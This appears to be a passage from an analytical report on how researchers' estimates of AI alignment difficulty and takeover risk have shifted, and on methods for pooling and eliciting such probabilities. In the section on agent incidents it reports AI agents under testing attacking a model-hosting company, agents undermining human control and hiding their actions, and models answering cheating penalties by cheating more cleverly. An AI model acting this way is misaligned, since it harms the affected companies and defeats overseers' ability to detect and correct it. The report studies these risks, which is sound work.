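For example, if answers given a week apart differ by a standard deviation of 14 points, and answers given a year apart by 20, about half of the variance over the year is noise. The panel also has to answer separate questions on difficulty, timing and the response of institutions to show what the real changes were about. The Forecasting Research Institute came fairly close to running such a panel with its sceptics and concerned participants, whose views hardly moved over eight weeks of debate. For longer periods, most of the evidence comes from individuals who have published more than one estimate.

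### Estimates that fell

David Dalrymple's estimate fell the furthest. He made the cut that Transformer reports, from 40–50% to 5–8%, in January 2026. By July he gave "less than five percent" in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The interview's introduction, which an AI model wrote, puts his 2022 figure in the seventies.

In the interview, Dalrymple gives several reasons for changing his view, most of them about the difficulty of alignment itself. He had long tested new models with questions meant to show whether they were becoming wise, and in 2025 some models began to answer well. He now thinks that models have a natural axis from good to evil, that learning from human text starts them slightly on the good side, and that training on written principles moves them further. He also expects commercial pressure to help, because misaligned products don't sell.

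He used to rely on the world agreeing to make everyone use AI safely, but he has since given up that hope. This should have raised his estimate, so he must have grown more optimistic about other factors than the overall fall suggests. Part of the reason is that he expects many aligned systems to work together against rogue ones, which would limit the harm from failures without making alignment easier.

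Dalrymple divides his remaining 5% among five dangers. Only one, that he is wrong about models' tendency towards wisdom, is plainly about alignment. The others include biological weapons and a military first strike. He also considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans inevitable and not necessarily bad, so his estimate isn't comparable with those of people who count it as doom.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 without publishing a probability. He told Transformer that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. One of his two main reasons concerns difficulty. He thinks models trained on human text understand human values "fairly innately", though a model could understand what people value without caring about it, so this covers only part of the problem. His other main reason is that people will get many attempts, partly because new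 models need so much capital. A sudden jump in capability would undermine only this second reason.

A person's overall estimate can also stay the same when two of their views change in opposite directions. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. Someone who looked only at his overall estimate could miss both the good news about difficulty and the bad news about whether people will do the work.

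### Estimates that rose

Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10% in 2022. A change to a single premise could explain this only if he raised either difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to about 78%. Changing any one of the other four would not have been enough, since even certainty about timelines would have brought the total only to about 8%. He more likely raised disempowerment, because he told Soares he might, so the increase is poor evidence about his view of difficulty.

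Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, has published enough figures to compare more closely. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) lists his probability of human extinction as 10–20%, and *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* charts a breakdown he published the same year. His later figures come from his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), the lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), and an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

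| Date | Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI takeover, with no deadline | 22% |
| 2023 | Takeover by systems that people build (part of the 22%) | 15% |
| 2023 | The same, if nobody makes any effort to avoid it | 50% |
| 9 September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| 9 September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
| Early November 2026 | Takeover, if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way | "something like a coin flip" |
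| 16 November 2026 | Takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |

The 15% figure had no deadline in 2023 but covered three years in 2026. Patel's earlier interview, *Paul Christiano*, describes Christiano's timelines as "relatively modest", with a 15% chance of very advanced AI by 2030. Multiplying that chance by the 22% chance of takeover gives a risk of about 3% by 2030, so his near-term estimate has since risen roughly fivefold.

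Most of the rise seems to come from timing. In November 2026 he thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. If we take his takeover risk over that year to be 10%, then

$$\frac{10\%}{1/3} = 30\%$$

is the implied risk once superintelligence exists. This is higher than 22%, but the inputs are rough, and the chance of superintelligence assumes no slowdown while the takeover risk does not. His estimate for a world that takes no care was about 50% in both years, though the conditions weren't quite the same. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, likewise remarks that, except for the timing, Christiano's picture is close to one he might have given in 2016.

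Christiano thinks a rapid acceleration would make the technical problem harder as well as raise the stakes. He also wrote in September of the "continued difficulty of alignment", which suggests he already thought it was difficult. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He could still give alignment even odds or better overall. If three independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, there would be a 78% chance that at least one works, though real approaches might well fail for the same reason.

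The OpenAI board member may not have raised his estimate from 4% to 10% between September and November. The title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, simplifies what he said. He could have kept his September estimate and still called the risk "more like" 10% than 1%, since 4% is four times as large as 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times as large as 4%. Constantin reports that the board member explained his change of view by pointing to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to a finding by METR, which measures AI capabilities. The mathematical results are evidence of how fast AI is improving, not of how hard it is to align.

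Others have also changed their minds mainly about timing. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that he was shortening his timelines because monumental changes might happen "within months rather than years". Shorter timelines leave less time to work on alignment, but someone can adopt them without believing that the problem itself is harder.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The previous November he had given "below 50%" for his three routes to catastrophe. An unchanged estimate of, say, 20% would fit both statements, so they don't show that his estimate rose. The revision he has described was to lower his estimate of the difficulty posed by goals that form in the first stage of training.

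A person's view can also seem to have changed when a careless report of it is compared with a later, accurate quotation. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's ten-year estimate correctly but then restates it as a risk "by 2030". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presents Christiano's September statement as support for a warning about extinction, but Christiano wrote about losing control of AI, after which "most people could die".

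### People who have not moved

Eliezer Yudkowsky's view seems to have stayed the same. Astral Codex Ten estimated that he put the risk above 90% in March 2023, and Shendruk lists him at above 95% in September 2026. Both figures are second-hand lower bounds, so the difference between them doesn't show that he became more pessimistic. They are also outcome probabilities, and neither source gives his estimate of how hard alignment is.

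Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and former investment banker, is at the other extreme. Shapira reports in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that in November 2026 Narayanan put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". Narayanan nevertheless expects AI to start improving itself within a year. He also gives a 5% chance that every human body will be discarded for silicon by 2050, so he evidently doesn't count that as doom. He mainly argues that competition, in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre, will keep any one AI from taking over. That could be true even if alignment is very hard.

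When AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil met in late November 2026, they disagreed mainly about how fast AI will advance. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil put the chance at about 20%. They also disagreed about how much it matters that current systems mostly seem nice. That question bears much more directly on how hard alignment will be, but Patel's summary has no numbers for it.

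### Whether the agent incidents changed minds about difficulty

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and more incidents came to light over the following months. These incidents affected Christiano's stated view of the technical problem more clearly than anyone else's. In 2023 he thought it was quite unclear how hard the problem was. He listed open questions, such as whether models trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones, and had little sympathy for people who were confident either way.

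By September 2026 he was writing that training agents to get as much reward as they can might lead them to undermine human control and hide what they had done. Recent incidents, he wrote, suggested that this was "not just a theoretical possibility". In his November lectures he argued that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that it mainly lacked agents that saw humans as obstacles and wanted to take over completely. He also described models that respond to penalties for cheating by cheating more cleverly, which suggests that the penalties may hide cheating instead of stopping it. Christiano and Wiblin present these as reasons for alarm, but they give no probability for alignment's difficulty that we could compare with an earlier one.

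Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso made the statements described above before the Hugging Face attack became public, so those statements don't show whether the two men remained optimistic after hearing about it. Narayanan did discuss the attack and kept his estimate at zero, saying he expected far crazier things to happen. Häggström uses the attack as a model for how a larger takeover might begin, but the revision he describes is about timing.

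How far an incident should move somebody depends on how surprising it was. Take two invented researchers who both give a 30% chance that alignment is hard. One thought an attack like this had a 60% chance of happening if alignment is hard and 30% if it isn't. Her new estimate should be

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.60}{0.30 \times 0.60 + 0.70 \times 0.30} \approx 46\%$$

The other expected careless testing to produce such an attack anyway, with probabilities of 90% and 80%, so his estimate should rise only to about 33%. A person who reacts little may therefore have already expected the news rather than ignored it. None of the statements above includes a probability for difficulty from both before and after July 2026, so nobody can use them to measure how much the incidents changed anyone's estimate.

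### Answers that depend on the day or the audience

Some respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey warned that their numbers were unstable. One, who gave 68% to the research question and 63% to the intentions question, wrote that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move the answers by tens of percentage points. Another refused to choose single figures and said their answers usually stayed within 10–50% for research and 10–90% for intentions. A third answered 20% and 40% but asked people not to take the numbers seriously, because it would be easy to sway them in either direction.

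Other answers may have been too stable. A respondent at OpenAI had mostly reused estimates from years of thinking about similar questions, noticed that they had hardly changed in about two years, and wondered whether to look for evidence that might change them. Another admitted that one answer was partly anchored on things said a year or two earlier and might need updating. If asked again, such people would have given consistent numbers partly because they remembered their old ones.

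Christiano wrote in 2023 that he gives different numbers on different days, sometimes because of new evidence but usually because the numbers are imprecise. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He advised readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. The footnote with his 2026 estimates has a similar warning that he has no model that produces precise or stable numbers.

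People may also adjust an estimate for their audience. In the discussion of Bensinger's results, one participant recalled two conversations with people who might be put off by a high probability of transformative AI arriving soon. The participant later noticed that they had unintentionally given lower figures than usual. They had also felt uneasy answering a survey in August 2020, where their answer would be 65% when respected colleagues might say 10%, but they gave their real estimates anyway. The conversations were about timelines, but the same embarrassment could affect answers about alignment.

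The pressure can also push estimates up. Bensinger warned that respondents who knew that he worked at MIRI and that he considered the risk high might have raised their answers to please him. If a person gives a low number in public and a higher one in an anonymous survey, the difference looks like a revision even when their belief hasn't changed.

### Two readings of a large revision

A large revision may show that a person responds to evidence. Dalrymple had a test for new models, reports that their answers improved, and publicly changed his mind. Treating every such revision as proof that the first estimate was worthless would favour people who never revise theirs.

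But going from 45% to 6.5%, the midpoints of Dalrymple's ranges, divides the odds of extinction by about 12. To justify that change, he must have seen evidence about 12 times as likely in a world where humanity survives as in one where AI kills everyone. He calls that evidence so empirical "that I can't even transfer" it. Other specialists have access to the same models and remain much more worried, partly because good behaviour from systems that aren't yet superhuman may be nearly as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy.

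On the other reading, revisions this large suggest that the original estimates carried little information. Shendruk calls such a number "a hunch with a percent sign" because there is no record of past extinctions to base it on. This is too strong if it means that the numbers reveal nothing about the people who give them. Christiano's estimate for a world without precautions was about the same in 2023 and 2026, and Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic than Christiano in both years. Their figures reflect a lasting difference of opinion, whether or not either opinion is accurate.

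A little mathematics helps to separate the two readings. If people revise their estimates only when they learn something, today's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow. Otherwise they should change it now. It follows that, for an estimate that starts at *p*₀, the squares of all the later revisions up to the day the question resolves should on average add up to

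$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1 - p_0)$$

For an estimate of 50%, this total is 0.25. Christiano gives the example of saying 50%, 66% and 33% on successive days. Those two changes add up to 0.13, more than half of the movement expected over the whole life of the question. Almost all of that has to be noise, as he says himself. Dalrymple's January revision was about 60% of the expected total for someone starting at 45%. Good evidence could justify one revision that large, but a forecaster who made several, back and forth, would probably be reporting changes in mood.

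Stable estimates are ambiguous too. Yudkowsky may have stayed above 90% because events went roughly as he expected, or because he gave too little weight to models that behaved better than he had feared. Narayanan's estimate is easier to judge because it is exactly zero, and under the rules of probability no evidence can change an estimate of zero.

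## Combining answers and asking a better question

An estimate of zero also causes problems when somebody combines it with other people's estimates. A single zero makes the group's figure zero under one widely recommended rule, whatever everyone else answered, but hardly affects it under others. Anyone quoting a figure for "the experts" has to choose a rule, and the choice can move the figure as much as a real change of opinion would.

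### Three rules for combining probabilities

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean of the *n* answers:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}$$

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that averaging is correct when the answers describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. Suppose two specialists answer 1% and 10%, and only one of them understands alignment, but we can't tell which. Each answer is equally likely to be the one we should use, so we should say 5.5%. The drawback is that the mean barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives about 5%, and so does averaging 10% with one in a trillion.

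The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the middle two when the number of answers is even. Extreme answers have little effect on it, which is useful if some respondents may have misread the question. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers are from the middle.

For the geometric mean of odds, we first turn each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the claim is false, so that 80% becomes 4. We then multiply the odds together and take the *n*th root:

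$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

This rule is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), it gives experts' low probabilities more influence than the mean does. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the rule combines 0.1% and 50% into about 3%, whereas their mean is 25%.

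*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) gives another argument for the geometric mean of odds: when everyone sees the same new evidence, the result is the same whether they update on it before or after their answers are combined. Suppose one person gives 20% to "alignment is hard" and another gives 80%. A training method then fails in a way that is four times as likely if alignment is hard. If we combine their answers first, we get 50%, and the failure raises that to 80%. If they both update first, they reach 50% and 94%, which also combine to 80%. With the arithmetic mean, combining first gives 80% and updating first gives 72%.

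The geometric mean of odds was also slightly more accurate than the median or the mean on about 850 resolved Metaculus questions. Its average squared error was 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the mean. Nobody can run the same test on alignment difficulty until the answer is known.

The rule can produce difficulty distributions that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among three levels, each giving 50% to a different level and 25% to each of the other two. Applying the rule to each level separately gives every level 32.5%, which totals less than 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses a case like this to argue for the mean, which gives each level a third. Rescaling the results to total 100% also works, but then the figure for one level can depend on whether the survey asked about the others.

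### Applying the rules to Carlsmith's reviewers

Ten of Carlsmith's reviewers gave his difficulty premise a probability in comparable form: 0.1%, 15%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 65%, 70%, 75%, 75% and 80%. (Soares mainly answered the three-premise version, and one reviewer gave no figure.)

| Rule | All ten | If the lowest answer were 1% | Without the lowest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | 50% | 56% |
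| Median | 57.5% | 57.5% | 65% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 38% | 44% | 56% |

A writer could therefore report, without misquoting anyone, that the reviewers think alignment is unlikely, as likely as not, or likely to be "much harder" in Carlsmith's sense.

The 38% figure is low because of David Thorstad's answer of 0.1%. In log odds, it takes five answers of 80% to cancel his. If he had answered 1%, the figure would have been 44%, yet few people could say with confidence whether their belief in such a premise is nearer to one in a hundred or one in a thousand. The median is also sensitive to his answer. Without it, the median rises by 7.5 points, more than the mean does, because nobody answered between 50% and 65%.

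Whether to leave Thorstad out depends on what the figure is for. He answered the question Carlsmith asked, and doubting that AI systems will seek power is a legitimate reason to reject the premise, so a summary of the reviewers' opinions has to include him. Someone who wants to know how hard the technical research is could reasonably exclude him, since his answer is probably mostly about something else. They should decide on such exclusions before seeing the answers, because afterwards it is too easy to remove people whose answers are inconvenient.

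Dietrich and List similarly distinguish representing a group's members fairly from making the best use of their evidence. They think the mean can be defended for the first purpose but not the second. Neither purpose justifies calling the result the view of "the experts", because ten people who reviewed one report aren't a sample of any larger group.

### When to report a group as divided

A combined figure can describe an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose an optimist gives a 79% chance that alignment is easy, 20% that it is moderate and 1% that it is very hard, while a pessimist gives 1%, 20% and 79%. The arithmetic mean is 40%, 20% and 40%, which still shows the disagreement. Geometric pooling, which takes the geometric mean for each level and rescales the results to 100%, gives about 24%, 53% and 24%. The moderate level comes out as most likely only because each person almost rules out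 the level the other favours. A funder who saw only the pooled figures might spend most of the budget preparing for a level that both people think unlikely.

One practical check is to combine the answers using more than one rule and to leave out each respondent in turn. If the combined figure crosses a line that would change a decision, a report should describe the group as divided. Carlsmith's reviewers fail this check. Five of the ten gave 65% or more, four gave 40% or less and one gave 50%, and a reader learns more from that breakdown than from any of the averages.

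Another option is to give a range instead of a single probability, which *Opinion Pooling* discusses as "imprecise probabilities". For the ten reviewers, the full range of 0.1% to 80% is too wide to be much use. A single figure is fine when the answers are close together, or when a decision depends only on the average, as with a small bet.

### How shared sources reduce the value of extra answers

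Suppose ten researchers each raise their probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 60%. If they have all read the same paper and agree about it, the group's figure should be 60%. If each has run a separate experiment and the results are independent, every experiment multiplies the odds by 1.5, and together they give

$$1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

or a probability of about 98%. The ten answers are identical in both cases, so no rule can choose between 60% and 98% without knowing where they came from.

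Carlsmith's reviewers had all read the same report, so multiplying their odds would be a bad choice. Starting from 50%, it would give 0.8% for all ten reviewers and 89% without Thorstad. A milder version, called extremizing, pushes a combined figure away from 50% to allow for evidence that people don't share. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) explains that the plain mean tends to be underconfident, which is one reason forecasting projects extremize. But doubling the reviewers' average log odds would lower the figure from 38% to 28% with Thorstad included and raise it from 56% to 61% without him, so his answer alone would determine the direction of the correction.

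Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, everyone's errors are equally large and the errors of any two people have the same correlation, ρ. The average of *n* answers is then as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

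independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten people count as 1.8, and even a million would count as fewer than two. Kauk's 241 language models, which probably learned from the same published polls, are an extreme example of the problem.

The 1,321 researchers who answered AI Impacts' general extinction question in 2023 would count as about ten independent forecasters if their errors had a correlation of only 0.1. This limits what we can learn about AI from their average, but they still count as 1,321 separate people when we use the survey to measure what machine learning researchers believe.

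Nobody can measure how correlated respondents' errors about alignment difficulty are, because that requires knowing the right answer. An organiser can still ask respondents which papers and colleagues influenced them most. If most of a group names the same three essays, adding one respondent from a different research tradition would probably improve the combined estimate more than adding ten from the same office.

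### A procedure for asking about difficulty

Analysts already have protocols for eliciting probabilities from experts when data are scarce. In Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, experts also answer questions whose answers the analyst knows or will learn, and the analyst gives more weight to experts who do well on them. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) has experts answer privately, compare anonymous answers and reasons, discuss them, and then answer privately again. Most of the steps in these methods also apply to alignment, though neither was designed for it.

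A survey of how hard alignment is should name the AI system and the standard of success. It should ask for answers in measurable terms, such as researcher-years or the probability that a stated method will be enough, because "harder" has no unit. It should ask about the chance of catastrophe separately, once assuming researchers find a method in time and once assuming they don't.

Organisers should randomise the wording and the scale, since both can change answers a lot. This works best in large surveys. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, splitting 400 people into two equal groups gives a standard error of 3 points for the difference between the group means. With 40 people it is about 9.5 points, so a small survey would detect only the largest effects. Organisers of a small survey would do better to ask everyone both versions, in random order and some days apart.

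Respondents should write down their reasons before they see anyone else's. The organiser should then ask the same people again, once after a week or two and once after a year, to separate changes of opinion from noise.

The survey should also include questions that will soon resolve, as a 2025 survey by the AI Digest did. The research group Epoch AI reports that 421 people forecast AI progress for the end of that year. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were much less accurate on the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies, with a median forecast of $16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion. The survey may have caused part of this error by giving them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. A question on the risk from AI persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped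 the category the question relied on. An organiser needs to check the baselines and decide in advance how to handle a question if a company changes its rules.

Near-term questions won't settle the larger disagreement. In the same survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts as people who expected it later.

### A sample question

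Here is one way to put the question, using researcher-years as the unit:

> Consider AI systems that can complete, without help, research projects that would take ten machine learning researchers six months. An alignment method succeeds if at least 99% of such systems trained with it work inside an AI company for a year without trying to deceive their overseers, resist correction or shutdown, or gain unauthorized access. Suppose researchers start from what is public on 1 January 2027, and nobody deploys such a system before they finish. What is the probability that they find a successful method within 1,000 researcher-years of further work, within 10,000, within 100,000, and with any amount of work? Work by AI systems counts as the number of researcher-years it saves.

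A respondent who answers 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% has given a whole difficulty distribution. She puts 20% on less than 1,000 researcher-years, 25% on 1,000 to 10,000, 25% on 10,000 to 100,000, 20% on more than 100,000, and 10% on no method existing. Dearnaley's rough published figures imply that 40,000 to 90,000 person-years of work remain, which fits within the 10,000 to 100,000 range, though he was estimating alignment in general.

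The most obvious objection is that effort isn't a single quantity. Ten thousand researcher-years could mean 5,000 people working for two years or 100 people working for a century, and if each insight depends on the one before, only the century-long effort may solve the problem. A follow-up question can separate these cases: how would the answer for 10,000 researcher-years change if the work had to fit into two years? Of two people who first said 45%, one might say 40% and the other 5%, and only the second thinks a crash programme would fail.

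That doesn't remove the objection entirely, because researchers differ in talent, they need computing power as well as time, and people will disagree about how many researcher-years an AI assistant saves. Asking about a specific method avoids these problems. The question would describe the same system and ask for the probability that the alignment methods a named company used on its latest model in 2026 would succeed. But each such question covers only one level of difficulty, so a survey would need several to get a distribution.

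Precise criteria may also miss what people care about. A system could behave well for a year because it is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, or its deception could be too subtle for anyone to notice. Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about RE-Bench, a benchmark made up of machine learning research problems. Its tasks are much cleaner than real research, so a high score doesn't show that AI can automate that research. A looser standard, such as "the system is trustworthy", is closer to the real worry, but each respondent decides what it means.

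It is better to keep the precise criteria and ask how much they leave out. The survey could add: "If a system meets this standard, how likely is it that people could safely let it design its successor?" Suppose someone gives 70% to a successful method within 100,000 researcher-years and 40% to this follow-up. The chance that researchers find such a method and that its systems can be trusted with that task is then

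$$0.70 \times 0.40 = 28\%$$

If most respondents answered 95% to the follow-up question, the criteria would be close to what they care about. If most answered 40%, a headline figure of 70% would be badly misleading.

### Whether to ask for probabilities at all

Some critics think that no wording can fix such questions. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people forecasting existential risk from AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. In her view, combining the forecasts only turns many baseless numbers into "a single baseless number". Readers trust a famous researcher's percentage because of the researcher's reputation. She also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfake fraud.

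She is right that combining answers can't supply evidence that none of the respondents had. If everyone relies on the same few arguments, a thousand answers add little to the first ten. Her argument is strongest against a combined probability of extinction by 2100, which depends on a long chain of guesses about technology and institutions.

This argument is weaker against questions about difficulty. Alignment researchers have used current methods and seen some fail, so they have relevant knowledge about whether a method would work on a slightly more capable system. Nobody has shown that this makes them better forecasters than outsiders, but a survey with near-term questions could test it. Shendruk supports her claim that experts guess no better than the public with a passage in which Grace and colleagues warn that experts often forecast poorly. The passage is a good reason to distrust experts,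 but it doesn't compare them with the public.

Refusing to ask for estimates also leaves people acting on unstated ones. A foundation that funds alignment research instead of a campaign to slow AI down has judged how hard alignment is, even if it never writes down a percentage. Separate figures for difficulty and catastrophe can also correct a false impression. Someone who has seen only the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe might assume they expect alignment to be easy, but they gave Carlsmith's difficulty premise a 58% probability.

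The worry about distraction applies mainly to how people publish the results. A technical survey that reports the spread of answers and the respondents' reasons is unlikely to crowd out news about fraud, but a press release with a single probability of doom might. An organiser who can't say what would count as success, or who intends to publish only an average, would do better to ask for reasons and leave out the percentages.
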